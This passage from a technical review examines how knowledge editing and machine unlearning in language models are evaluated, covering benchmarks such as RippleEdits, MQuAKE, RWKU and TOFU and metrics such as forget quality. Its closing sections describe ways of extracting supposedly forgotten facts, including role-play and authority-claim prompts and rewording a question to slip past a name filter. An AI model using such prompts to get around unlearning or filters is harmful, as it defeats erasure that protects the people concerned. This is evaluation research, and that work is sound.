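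Yang and colleagues removed these aids one at a time, using Llama 3 8B and 3,000 questions. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it. GRACE and WISE store edits in added memory instead of overwriting the original parameters. MEMIT extends ROME to several layers and many facts.

| Test conditions | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
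| Instructions precede the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| No teacher forcing | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| A judge model replaces token matching | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| The model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

Little of the fall in scores is due to the questions themselves. When Yang and colleagues switched to the realistic test, the average score over all methods and three models dropped from 96.5 to 55.7 per cent on CounterFact and from 95.6 to 38.9 per cent on QAEdit.

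The last row may be a little harsh. After the right answer, edited models often added something irrelevant or false, which is a real failure, but sometimes they just repeated the answer. A user who reads "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" three times still learns who won the first Nobel Prize in physics. An evaluator could score the first answer and the rest of the text separately.

A company that corrects facts on request would also have to make many edits to one model. After 1,000 successive edits on QAEdit, the average success rate in the realistic test was about 9 per cent. Fine-tuning had the highest rate, at 40.5 per cent, but it preserved at most a fifth of the answers to unrelated questions. GRACE preserved all the answers to unrelated questions, but only about 2 per cent of its edits succeeded.

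### What should change along with the fact

If Kurz worked in London, the river through the city where she worked is the Thames. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call this kind of consequence a ripple effect. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six criteria, which they illustrate by giving the musician Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The right-hand column applies the same criteria to Kurz.

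| Criterion | Prince's new sibling | Kurz's new workplace |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's siblings include Prince | People who worked in London include Kurz |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | The river in the city where she worked is the Thames |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe | The mother of the singer Desi Halban worked in London |
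| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling | Selma Halban-Kurz worked in London |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | Any other cities where she worked stay on the list |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same | Her birthplace is the same |

The three subsets of RippleEdits contain 4,000 edits, although the paper's abstract gives 5,000. Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND on models from 2019 to 2023. They counted only edits that had succeeded and only questions the model could answer before the edit. Even so, average accuracy ranged from 38 to 66 per cent. Those averages include subject aliasing, on which no method scored below 86.8 per cent. Scores on logical generalisation were much lower, especially for well-known subjects. On the model GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8 per cent for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 per cent for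 popular ones.

Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than any change to the parameters. On Meta's first Llama model, it beat ROME by 29 points. This shows that the model could infer the consequences of the fact when it was in the prompt.

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) focuses on multi-hop questions. If an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the model's answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. The benchmark has 9,218 cases with invented edits and 1,868 with real changes between 2021 and 2023. Each case has three wordings of the question, and the model passes if it answers at least one correctly.

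After MEMIT edited GPT-J, the model recalled 96.2 per cent of the invented edits but answered only 7.0 per cent of the multi-hop questions, or 11.8 per cent when it could write out its reasoning. Before editing, it had answered 40.5 per cent of the original versions of those questions. Zhong and colleagues reached 38.9 per cent with GPT-J using MeLLo, a program that keeps the edits in a separate list and has the model check each step of its reasoning against them. But MeLLo doesn't change the model's parameters, so anyone who runs the model without the list gets the old fact.

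Both benchmarks date from 2023, and newer work has changed the explanation more than the basic finding. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) again found high success on the edits but much lower accuracy on multi-hop questions. The gap was wider in smaller models.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, separates two kinds of question that MQuAKE mixes. Suppose an edit makes a woman who founded a company a citizen of Japan. To answer "What is the citizenship of the founder of her company?", the model only has to produce the new value, Japan. To answer "Who is the head of state of her country?", it has to combine the new value with another fact about Japan. Accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning was 81 to 89 per cent on the first kind and about 30 per cent on the second. The first kind made up 241 of the 300 two-hop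 cases in one of Shi's test sets, so a high overall score on MQuAKE can hide poor performance on the second.

The study's three models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, recalled 97 to 100 per cent of the edits. They could also supply most of the facts needed for the next step, and answered 51 to 54 per cent of the harder questions correctly with their original facts. Shi traced the problem to the model's internal activity at the words "her country". After fine-tuning, that activity was still closer to the old country than to the new one in 62 per cent of cases. When Shi replaced it with the activity that the word "Japan" normally produces, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version roughly doubled.

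Shi's method, LEGIBLE, trains the model to produce that activity itself. It raised accuracy on the harder questions to between 62 and 71 per cent, but specificity remained poor. The edited models still correctly answered only 46 to 66 per cent of the questions they had previously got right about other subjects of the same relation, such as other people's citizenship. With fine-tuning alone, the figure was 26 to 42 per cent.

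Scores on these benchmarks also need care because researchers use different scoring rules. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) scores MQuAKE by whether the new answer is more probable than the old one, while Zhong and colleagues required the model to produce the new answer. RippleEdits counts only successful edits, which can leave very few to score. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), names made of several tokens often failed the initial check, and one comparison of logical generalisation rested on eight edits.

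### Using edits to erase a whole person

An editor can also set the new value to "unknown". Doing this for a whole person means editing many facts. Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026) explain in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* why methods designed for single facts do this badly. Those methods compute a separate change for each prompt. The changes for "Jackie Chan was born in" and "Jackie Chan starred in" may point in different directions and partly cancel out, so some wordings still bring up the old facts.

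Consistency-Aware Editing (CAE) starts with facts about the person from Wikidata, turns them into sentences and has a language model paraphrase them. It then selects the prompts whose internal representations cover the most ground, and about 70 were enough. For each prompt $x_j$, it looks for a small vector $\delta_j$ that makes the model express ignorance when added to the internal activity $h_j$ at the end of the person's name. It minimises

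$$-\log P(\text{unknown}\mid x_j;\,h_j+\delta_j)+\lambda\left\|(h_j+\delta_j)-\frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{k<j}(h_k+\delta_k)\right\|^2$$

The first term rewards an answer such as "I don't know". The second keeps the altered activity close to the average for the earlier prompts, so all the changes point in the same direction. CAE then combines the changes into one update and spreads it over several layers.

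Han and colleagues tested CAE on 100 of the people in RWKU, one at a time. The table gives scores out of 100 for Llama 3 8B. EMMET and AlphaEdit are methods related to MEMIT.

| Method | Questions about the target (lower is better) | Questions about associates (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 79.6 | 90.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 58.1 | 84.1 |
| EMMET | 29.0 | 79.9 |
| MEMIT | 26.6 | 76.4 |
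| CAE | 15.9 | 72.2 |

CAE removed the most knowledge and also did the most damage to knowledge about associates. Han and colleagues rank it first by averaging the two results, which gives a point of forgetting the same weight as a point of retained knowledge about someone else. They also say CAE removed more than prompt-based methods, but their table gives a lower score, 12.8, for simply instructing the model to forget, although this did much more damage to knowledge about associates.

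The scores by question type are more informative. MEMIT cut the score on simple questions from 0.72 to 0.16, but the score on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.76 to 0.82. The model had evidently stopped producing the facts but could still recognise them. CAE lowered both scores, to 0.09 on simple questions and 0.30 on multiple-choice questions. Its score on reverse questions was also about 0.30, perhaps because CAE acts on the person's name and has less effect when the question leaves the name out.

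On *TOFU*'s invented authors, CAE cut the average probability of the correct answers from 0.99 to 0.15 and word overlap with those answers from 0.98 to 0.28. MEMIT cut them less, to 0.41 and 0.37. Preference optimisation scored higher than CAE on forgetting and retention combined (0.745 against 0.724). It reduced word overlap almost to zero but left the correct answers with a probability of 0.35.

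Han and colleagues also removed five people from one model in succession and correctly concluded that earlier removals held. But the score for the fourth person, listed as Warren, fell from 0.85 to 0.26 after the first three removals, before anyone had tried to remove him. A single sequence of five people can't show how often this happens, but the evaluator should test people still to be removed as well as those already removed.

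### Does "unknown" or a falsehood count as erasure?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Editing as Unlearning* that it makes sense to treat unlearning as an edit that replaces a fact with a refusal, because a model that had never seen the fact would normally respond "I don't know". This is plausible for chatbots trained to decline questions about unfamiliar names, but less so for models that tend to guess. An evaluator can test this by asking the model the same questions about invented people and measuring how often it declines.

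Even a model that refuses appropriately may retain the fact. Li, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEdit on Llama 2 7B to replace 40 pretrained facts with refusals. Word overlap with the correct answers fell to 0.08, compared with 0.65 for GRACE, but the model assigned those answers a probability of 0.35 with both methods. AlphaEdit changed the model's output far more than it changed the probability of the correct answers.

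Replacing a fact with a falsehood has the same weakness, and it also creates a new inaccurate statement about someone who may have complained about inaccuracy. The old value may also be recoverable from related facts, and *ThinkEval* (2025) tests for this with a series of questions. A false value is therefore a poor choice for a real person, even if the edit scores well on a test that only checks for the old answer.

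Edits don't always produce the kind of answer they were meant to. Han and colleagues asked edited models what nickname Jackie Chan acquired as a construction worker in Australia. The correct answer is "Jackie". The model edited with MEMIT answered "The Smiling Assassin", and the one edited with EMMET answered "The Gasman". The CAE model replied that it could find nothing about a person named Jackie acquiring a nickname there. This refusal repeats "Jackie" from the question, so ROUGE-L recall would give it the same full score as a correct answer.

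## Judging whether a person has been forgotten

An evaluator can judge forgetting by two standards. The first is that the model scores low on questions about the target person and about as well as before on everything else. This requires only questions and answers, so it works for anyone, famous or obscure. The second is that nobody can tell the model apart from a reference model that never learned about the person. This requires having such a reference model, which in practice means testing on invented people.

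A score of zero is ideal under the first standard but suspicious under the second. Even a reference model that was never trained on text about Stephen King can guess a few answers about him correctly.

### Low scores on the target, high scores on everything else

RWKU applies the first standard. In its main experiment, Jin and colleagues (2024) made Llama 3 8B forget one famous person at a time and averaged the results over 100 people. Before unlearning, the model scored 79.6 out of 100 on questions about these people and 90.7 on questions about their associates. Phi-3 Mini scored 51.8 and 58.3.

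In the table, "removed" is the share of the target's score that disappeared, and "kept" is the share of the associates' score that remained. The four training methods updated all the parameters.

| Method | Llama 3: removed | Llama 3: kept | Phi-3: removed | Phi-3: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 84% | 61% | 31% | 93% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 67% | 80% | 54% | 88% |
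| Refusal training | 58% | 74% | 0% | 101% |
| Gradient ascent | 47% | 87% | 58% | 86% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 47% | 61% | 49% | 69% |

On Llama 3, refusal training was worse than negative preference optimisation on both measures, since it removed less and kept less. Choosing between negative preference optimisation and gradient ascent is harder because one removed more and the other kept more. The ranking also depends on the model. The prompt instruction removed the most from Llama 3 but less than a third from Phi-3, and refusal training had no effect on Phi-3.

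Refusal training suppressed Llama 3's direct answers about the targets far more than its fill-in-the-blank answers. Scores on questions about the associates show the same pattern, falling from 85.3 to 45.6 on direct questions and from 95.6 to 86.9 on fill-in-the-blank ones. The model evidently also began declining questions about people it should still have known about.

General tests detected only some of the damage. On MMLU, Llama 3 scored 65.7 before unlearning and at least 64.1 after each of the four training methods. But direct preference optimisation cut the model's TriviaQA score from 53.5 to 25.8. Jin and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for inventing facts about one person makes it more likely to invent facts in general.

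### Does the model still recognise the text?

A membership inference attack tests whether a text was in a model's training data. The simplest version measures how improbable the text is under the model, since models tend to assign higher probability to their training data. In the table, a higher score means that a passage looks less like training data, judging by Llama 3's predictions. After successful forgetting, passages about the target should score clearly higher than unrelated ones.

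| Method | Passages about the target | Unrelated passages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 226.7 | 230.4 | −3.7 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 247.1 | 258.4 | −11.3 |
| Refusal training | 222.7 | 226.6 | −3.9 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 278.9 | 263.2 | 15.7 |
| Gradient ascent, text written by the model | 258.6 | 231.0 | 27.6 |
| Gradient ascent, Wikipedia text | 1640.9 | 766.2 | 874.7 |

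Refusal training left the difference almost unchanged, which supports the idea that it affected the model's answers more than its knowledge. Jin and colleagues conclude that most of the methods fail this test.

The last two rows come from the same method with different training texts. Both versions left almost the same score on questions about the target (41.9 and 41.4), but they affected the passages very differently. Training against Wikipedia text made the passages about the target seven times as surprising to the model as before, and even unrelated passages became three times as surprising. An ordinary biography would probably be a little surprising to a reference model, but not that surprising. An extreme score can therefore reveal that someone has trained the model to forget this person.

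### Forgetting many people at once

A company that receives erasure requests will have to remove more than one person. Jin and colleagues also made Llama 3 forget 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 people together. Gradient ascent began to destroy the model at 30 people. Neither form of preference optimisation could fully remove the targets without harming what should have been kept. Refusal training was the most stable. They report that it had no significant effect on associates, although it had lowered the model's score on associates by a quarter when the targets were removed one at a time.

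### Newer results on the same benchmark

More recent models show the same trade-off. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tests LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B on the first ten people in RWKU. These models start with an answer that is all blanks and fill in several at a time, instead of writing from left to right. The paper's own method, MDU, trains the model to predict an answer about the target as if it couldn't see the question. A setting called $\tau$ controls what the model learns to predict. At 1 it imitates its own earlier predictions with the question hidden, and at 0 it treats every token as equally likely.

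The table uses simple averages over the question types, so its percentages are only roughly comparable with the earlier ones.

| Method | LLaDA: removed | LLaDA: kept | Dream: removed | Dream: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 81% | 48% | 36% | 79% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 83% | 48% | 43% | 79% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 84% | 52% | 14% | 91% |
| MDU, $\tau=0$ | 97% | 60% | 59% | 75% |
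| MDU, $\tau=1$ | 81% | 83% | 38% | 92% |

MDU with $\tau$ at 1 gives the most promising result here, but ten people are a small sample. The Dream figures need checking. Six of the eight published scores for gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation are identical to three decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

The high removal rates on LLaDA are partly misleading. When Lee and colleagues asked who starred in *Enter the Dragon*, four of the five standard methods left the model producing fragments or repeated words, and the fifth left it producing nothing. The MDU model answered "Bruce Willis". Under ROUGE-L recall, this answer scores 0.5 because it shares one word with "Bruce Lee", while the word "that" repeated seven times scores 0, the best possible score for forgetting. Gradient ascent lowered LLaDA's MMLU accuracy only from 39.5 to 38.8 per cent, so an evaluator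 who looked only at the totals could easily miss the broken output.

RWKU also has no reference model, so nobody knows what score a model should get once it has really forgotten a person. Suppose that a model with no knowledge of the targets would score 15 by guessing, a figure invented for this example. Llama 3 should then lose 64.6 points. Negative preference optimisation removed 53.4, which would be 83 per cent of the required drop, instead of the 67 per cent calculated by assuming that the score should fall to zero. The prompt instruction, which lowered the score to 12.8, would have gone too far. Questions about invented people give a rough estimate of the guessing score, but a reference model is needed to establish the correct target.

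### The truth ratio

Maini and colleagues designed *TOFU* to make that comparison possible. Their test starts with a question, such as which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes in. GPT-4 rewords the correct answer as "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction" and writes five wrong answers in the same format, including one that ends in "Romance". The test uses a reworded answer because the model trained on the original wording and may assign it a high probability for that reason alone.

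The truth ratio compares the wrong answers with the reworded correct one:

$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a\in A}P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $A$ is the set of wrong answers, $\tilde a$ is the reworded correct answer, and $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponent converts the probability of a whole answer into a typical probability per token, so that long answers don't score lower just because they have more tokens.

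If the correct answer has a value of 0.40 and the wrong ones average 0.10, the ratio is 0.10/0.40, or 0.25, and the model favours the correct answer by four to one. If unlearning lowers the correct answer's value to 0.12 and leaves the others unchanged, the ratio rises to 0.83.

A ratio of 1 can be the wrong target, because a reference model assigns some answers a higher probability than others. It may rate "Romance" as more likely than "Historical Fiction" for one author and happen to rate the right genre as more likely for another. Liu and colleagues compared two versions of their own unlearning method on *TOFU* and found that the version with more ratios near 1 was less like the reference model, whose ratios were more extreme.

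### Forget quality

The next step is therefore to compare all the ratios at once. The evaluator calculates the truth ratio for every question in the forget set, first with the altered model and then with the reference model. For any value $x$, let $F_U(x)$ be the share of the altered model's ratios that are no higher than $x$, and $F_R(x)$ the same share for the reference model. The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between them:

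$$D=\max_x\left|F_U(x)-F_R(x)\right|$$

If 70 per cent of the altered model's ratios are at or below 0.5, compared with 40 per cent of the reference model's, the gap at 0.5 is 0.30.

Forget quality is the p-value of this test, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A value near 0 means the models clearly differ, while a value near 1 means the test found no sign of a difference.

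Maini and colleagues rejected tests that compare averages, because two models can have the same average and very different spreads. They also rejected comparing raw probabilities, which can differ between two reference models trained from different random seeds. In their checks, as expected, comparing reference models trained on different shares of the authors gave p-values between 0.77 and 0.99 on forgotten authors, while comparing a reference model with one trained on all 200 authors gave a p-value of about $2\times10^{-19}$.

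### How the number of questions changes the result

With $n$ questions for the altered model and $m$ for the reference model, the test detects a difference at significance level $\alpha$ if

$$D>\sqrt{-\tfrac12\ln\tfrac{\alpha}{2}}\;\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}$$

At the 5 per cent level, the first square root is about 1.36. *TOFU*'s three forget sets contain 40, 200 and 400 questions, with these results:

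| Questions per model | Smallest gap the test detects | Forget quality if the gap is 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.0007 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.0000002 |

The same gap passes comfortably with 40 questions and fails by a wide margin with 400, so forget quality can't be compared between forget sets of different sizes. The test is easiest to pass with the smallest set, which is also the most like a real request from one or two people.

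This makes the usual pass mark doubtful. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), which introduced that method, treats a forget quality above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting. But a p-value above 0.05 only means that the test did not find a difference, which often happens when there is little data. The p-value of $2\times10^{-19}$ for a model that had forgotten nothing corresponds to a gap of 0.33 if the comparison used all 400 questions, or 0.38 if it used a sample of 300. With 40 questions, gaps of that size would give a forget quality between about 0.006 and 0.03, so a model with its knowledge fully intact would fail only narrowly.

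The smallest set also covers only two people, so its effective sample is even smaller. It would be better to report the gap $D$ itself with a confidence interval, and to set the largest acceptable gap in advance.

The first methods failed even this lenient test. Maini and colleagues tried four on Llama 2 7B, including gradient ascent and gradient difference, and none achieved a forget quality above 0.01 on the smallest set. Later methods scored much higher. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports 0.99 on the same set, but it takes each method's result from the point in training where forget quality was highest. A developer handling a real request couldn't pick that point, because finding it requires the reference model.

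One clear advantage of forget quality over RWKU's scores is that it can penalise a model for forgetting too much. In some runs in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024), forget quality reached its maximum and then fell as training continued. But Maini and colleagues warn that a model that produces only gibberish may give right and wrong answers similarly tiny probabilities and so pass the test. A high forget quality also can't show whether a little more training would bring the facts back.

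### Model utility

Maini and colleagues rely on a second score, model utility, to catch broken models. It combines three measures: the probability of the correct answer, ROUGE-L recall, and the truth ratio, converted to $\max(0,1-R_{\text{truth}})$ so that higher is better. They take each measure on questions about the invented authors in the retain set, real authors, and general facts about the world. Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine results:

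$$U=\frac{9}{\sum_{i=1}^{9}1/s_i}$$

Suppose eight scores are 0.90 and the ninth is 0.05, perhaps because the model can no longer write a coherent answer about other invented authors. The ordinary average would be 0.81, which looks good. The harmonic mean is 0.31, low enough to reveal the failure despite the eight high scores.

The three groups of questions also show how much unlearning damages other knowledge. When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to remove 10 authors from Llama 2, recall fell sharply for the other invented authors, fell less for real authors, and hardly changed for world facts. The single number doesn't show these differences, so an evaluator should publish the nine scores as well.

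Papers don't always calculate scores with the same name in the same way, so their results are comparable only if the formulas match. *TULIP* (2026) defines model utility as a plain average of ROUGE-L recall. *Replay What Matters* (2026) uses the geometric mean of the wrong answers' values in the truth ratio. If the five wrong answers have values of 0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01, their ordinary mean is 0.10 but their geometric mean is 0.057, which changes the ratio in the earlier example from 0.25 to 0.14.

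### Testing the tests

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), including Maini, tested whether such metrics detect knowledge. They trained 30 small Llama models on facts about 20 of the fictional authors in *TOFU*, some with the original wording and others with paraphrases or biographies. They trained another 30 without those facts, and some of these learned wrong answers or celebrity biographies instead. A good metric should score the first group higher.

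They also tested how reliable each metric remains when the model changes. First they compressed unlearned models to 4 bits per parameter, which adds no information and so shouldn't raise the score. Then they trained the models briefly on the forget set, to see whether the score recovered faster than it rose in a reference model learning the facts for the first time. The table gives results for 6 of the 12 metrics. The best possible score is 1 in every column, and 0.5 is chance in the first.

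| Metric | Detects knowledge | Holds after compression | Holds after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Membership inference (simplest version) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Extraction strength, the best metric overall, is the largest share of an answer that the model can complete word for word when given the part before it. If the model must be given the first three tokens of a ten-token answer, the score is 0.7.

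Many studies depend on ROUGE, but if an evaluator picked one model that knew the facts and one that didn't, ROUGE would rank them wrongly about a fifth of the time. The truth ratio was the best at detecting knowledge but did poorly after retraining. Dorna and colleagues used a version of it that divides the probability of the correct answer by the sum of the probabilities of a correct and a wrong answer. They didn't run these tests on forget quality, the p-value that *TOFU* derives from the truth ratio, so the 0.95 supports only the ratio itself. All the models in the experiment had 1 billion parameters.

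### How a ranking can put the ideal model seventh

Dorna and colleagues then compared eight unlearning methods on *TOFU*. They scored each method on forgetting, utility and privacy, and combined the scores with a harmonic mean. Privacy here means that membership inference attacks give similar results on the altered model and the reference model. The table shows the effect of leaving privacy out.

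| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three combined | Forgetting and utility only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Representation misdirection | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

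Gradient difference moved from last place to first. It made the model forget far more than the reference model had, which is a success if lower scores are always better but a failure if the aim is to match the reference model.

The 0.47 for the reference model follows from its scores for forgetting and utility. The published table repeats 0.58 there, apparently by mistake. Six of the eight methods score higher than 0.47, so a ranking that leaves out privacy places the reference model, which never saw the data, below six models that did. This is a clear argument for including a reference model in the comparison whenever one exists.

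Part of the reversal comes from how the researchers tuned the methods. They ran 27 tuning trials for each method and chose the settings with the best combination of forgetting and utility, because a developer normally has no reference model to tune against. This is realistic, but it favours settings that forget too much. Tuning gradient difference to stop earlier might well improve its privacy score.

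### Are the benchmarks too easy?

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that unlearning benchmarks are weak and sometimes misleading measures of progress. They found that 82 per cent of 72 unlearning papers from 2024 used separate questions for what the model should forget and what it should keep, although real users don't always keep the two apart.

The researchers joined two *TOFU* questions into one prompt, the first about a forgotten author and the second about one the model should still know. A reference model got the first wrong and the second right. A model trained to refuse answered neither. ECO, a method that uses a classifier to spot prompts about forgotten material, let both questions through in the published example, and the model named both authors. On average, refusal training and ECO preserved much less knowledge of the second author when the questions were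 paired than when they were asked separately. Gradient ascent looked weaker than both on single questions but was hardly affected by the pairing.

They also showed that a trivial program could nearly solve *TOFU*. It searches the question and the answer for a forgotten author's full name and replaces the answer with an apology if it finds one. The program blocked every answer about forgotten authors in the two smaller sets and 99.7 per cent in the largest, where it missed one that used only a surname. It let through every correct answer about the other authors. A user might well get past a similar filter for Stephen King by asking about "the author of *Carrie*".

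*TOFU*'s own measure, forget quality, is less vulnerable than this suggests. Thaker and colleagues scored the filter by counting refusals and correct answers. They acknowledge that a fixed apology doesn't match a reference model, and that the filter leaves the truth ratio undefined because it gives any answer containing the name a probability of zero. The experiment is a good reason not to rely on refusal counts, but it doesn't show that the filter would pass the forget quality test.

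They object that RWKU names a person to forget without specifying any data, then counts low scores on the target and high scores on associates as success. Some facts may belong to both, so a perfect result may be impossible. Jin and colleagues left out the data deliberately, because of the risk of leaks and because facts are hard to trace to training documents. Leaving it out brings RWKU closer to a real developer's situation but also makes its scores harder to interpret.

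Thaker and colleagues recommend benchmarks like *TOFU*, for which researchers can feasibly train a reference model. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) uses RWKU instead of such benchmarks, because removal of injected knowledge may look more durable than removal of pretrained knowledge. An evaluator with enough resources should test on invented people, to allow comparison with a reference model, and also on real people, to see whether the method still works on pretrained knowledge.

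In their section on limitations, Dorna and colleagues agree that current benchmarks are weak measures and call for more realistic ones. They had already paraphrased *TOFU*'s questions in their experiments, since a model may have overfitted to the exact wording. The paired questions are just as easy to adopt. The paper that describes the benchmarks as weak measures also includes an experiment on hazardous knowledge. When one wrong option in harmless multiple-choice questions was replaced with "SARS-CoV-2", the altered model's accuracy fell by 28 per cent. The equivalent for a person would be to ask who directed *The Shawshank Redemption* and list Stephen King among the wrong answers.

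### Comparing methods at more than one setting

Nearly every unlearning method has a setting that controls its strength, and results also depend on when training stops. Maini and colleagues found that with two of their four methods, utility first dropped sharply while forget quality rose, then recovered while forget quality declined. A single result from such a run therefore reflects the stopping point as much as the method.

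RWKU's results include a simple example. When Jin and colleagues used LoRA instead of updating all the parameters, every training method became gentler.

| Method and training | Removed from target | Kept for associates |
|---|---|---|
| Negative preference optimisation, LoRA | 12% | 96% |
| Gradient ascent, LoRA | 23% | 94% |
| Gradient ascent, all parameters | 47% | 87% |
| Negative preference optimisation, all parameters | 67% | 80% |

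On these four results, neither method is better in general. Gradient ascent is the better choice if a developer insists on keeping 85 per cent of the associates' score, and negative preference optimisation is better if 80 per cent is enough.

The thorough solution is to run each method at many settings and plot forgetting against utility. The best settings form a curve called the frontier, along which the model can forget more only by losing more of what it should keep. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, did this for seven methods on eight tests, with about 2,400 settings and roughly 2,000 hours of processor time. They summarise each frontier by the area under it, which is 1 if a method reached the target level of forgetting with no loss of utility. Their method, PINT, averaged 0.95, and the best of the others reached 0.90.

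The curves also revealed a flaw in *TOFU*. Two methods, one of them negative preference optimisation, produced models with higher utility than the original. Both trained the model further on answers from the retain set, and *TOFU* uses the same answers to measure utility. Shkabrii and colleagues cap utility at the original model's level, which they count as 100 per cent. The extra training therefore can't raise a score above that level, but it could still hide some damage.

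A less demanding approach is to fix the amount of damage in advance. Sondej and colleagues give each method 30 tuning trials and use the last version of the model before its predictions on 128 Wikipedia passages drift past a set limit. They can then compare how much each method removed for roughly the same damage. But general text may show little of the damage to facts about the target's associates, which are often damaged first. For a test about a person, it would make more sense to set the limit on the model's score on facts about the associates.

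Even a full curve depends on what the evaluator counts as utility. Shkabrii and colleagues taught a model the occupations and university subjects of 1,024 invented people, then tried to remove the occupations of 256 of them. Both PINT and representation misdirection reduced accuracy on those occupations to close to random guessing. On the same people's university subjects, accuracy stayed at 97 per cent with PINT but fell from 99 to 19 per cent with representation misdirection. A utility test that covered only other people would not have detected this difference.

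## Telling removed knowledge from knowledge the model no longer volunteers

A model can fail every direct question about a person and still have the knowledge, because unlearning may only have trained it to decline or answer falsely when the person is named. To tell suppression from removal, an evaluator has to try to get the facts out by other means, and then try the same means on a model that never learned them, because every check can suggest that knowledge remains when it doesn't.

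| Check | Sign of suppression | How a model without the fact could give the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Ask in other ways | Some wordings still bring out the fact | The wording, or the person's name, gives the answer away |
| Sample many answers | The right answer appears more often than in a reference model | Enough guesses will include the right one |
| Examine internal activity | A probe can read the fact from it | The probe relies on related information |
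| Retrain briefly | The facts return faster than a reference model learns them | The retraining material contains or implies the answers |

Suppose an altered model names Portland in 2 per cent of its answers about King's birthplace (all the numbers in this example are invented). A single answer will probably miss it, but a hundred answers will include it at least once with probability

$$1-0.98^{100}\approx 0.87$$

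A model that knows only that King is American might name Portland in 0.5 per cent of its answers. It would then have a 39 per cent chance of naming Portland at least once in 100 answers. Checking whether the right answer ever appears is therefore a poor test, and it's better to compare how often each model gives it. If the model being tested named Portland 20 times in 1,000 answers, and the model that knows only King's nationality named it 5 times, the difference would be clear.

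In the retraining check, an evaluator briefly trains the altered model on some of the forgotten facts and tests it on the others. If its score on the others rises from 10 to 60 per cent, while a reference model given the same training goes from 10 to 15, most of the gain comes from knowledge that survived. Birthdays suit this check because knowing one person's birthday doesn't help a model predict another's. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a test on pairs of names and birthdays. Researchers trained the facts into one set of layers, then tried to unlearn them with gradient ascent on other layers. Because the parameters that held the facts had not changed, retraining should have recovered information, and it did.

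The same check can also make a method that removed the knowledge look as if it failed. Feng, Xu and colleagues found in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model, and so re-teach it during the test, and that results vary widely across tasks.

### Strategic prompts

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tried the first check on a large scale in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (August 2026). A Microsoft Research blog post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (30 November 2026), describes the result as a gap between seeming to forget information and making that information hard to recover.

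One study trained Llama 3.2 3B on all 200 invented authors in *TOFU*, then tried four methods of removing its knowledge of two of them. For each of the 40 questions about those two, another language model wrote prompts in eight styles, including role play, claims of authority and multiple choice, and reworded and retried any that failed. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed, and anything above 0.2 counted as leakage.

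In the table, alternate preference optimisation is a method that penalises the true answers and rewards plausible substitutes.

| Method | Forget quality | Leakage, all eight styles | Leakage, direct style | Leakage, multiple choice |
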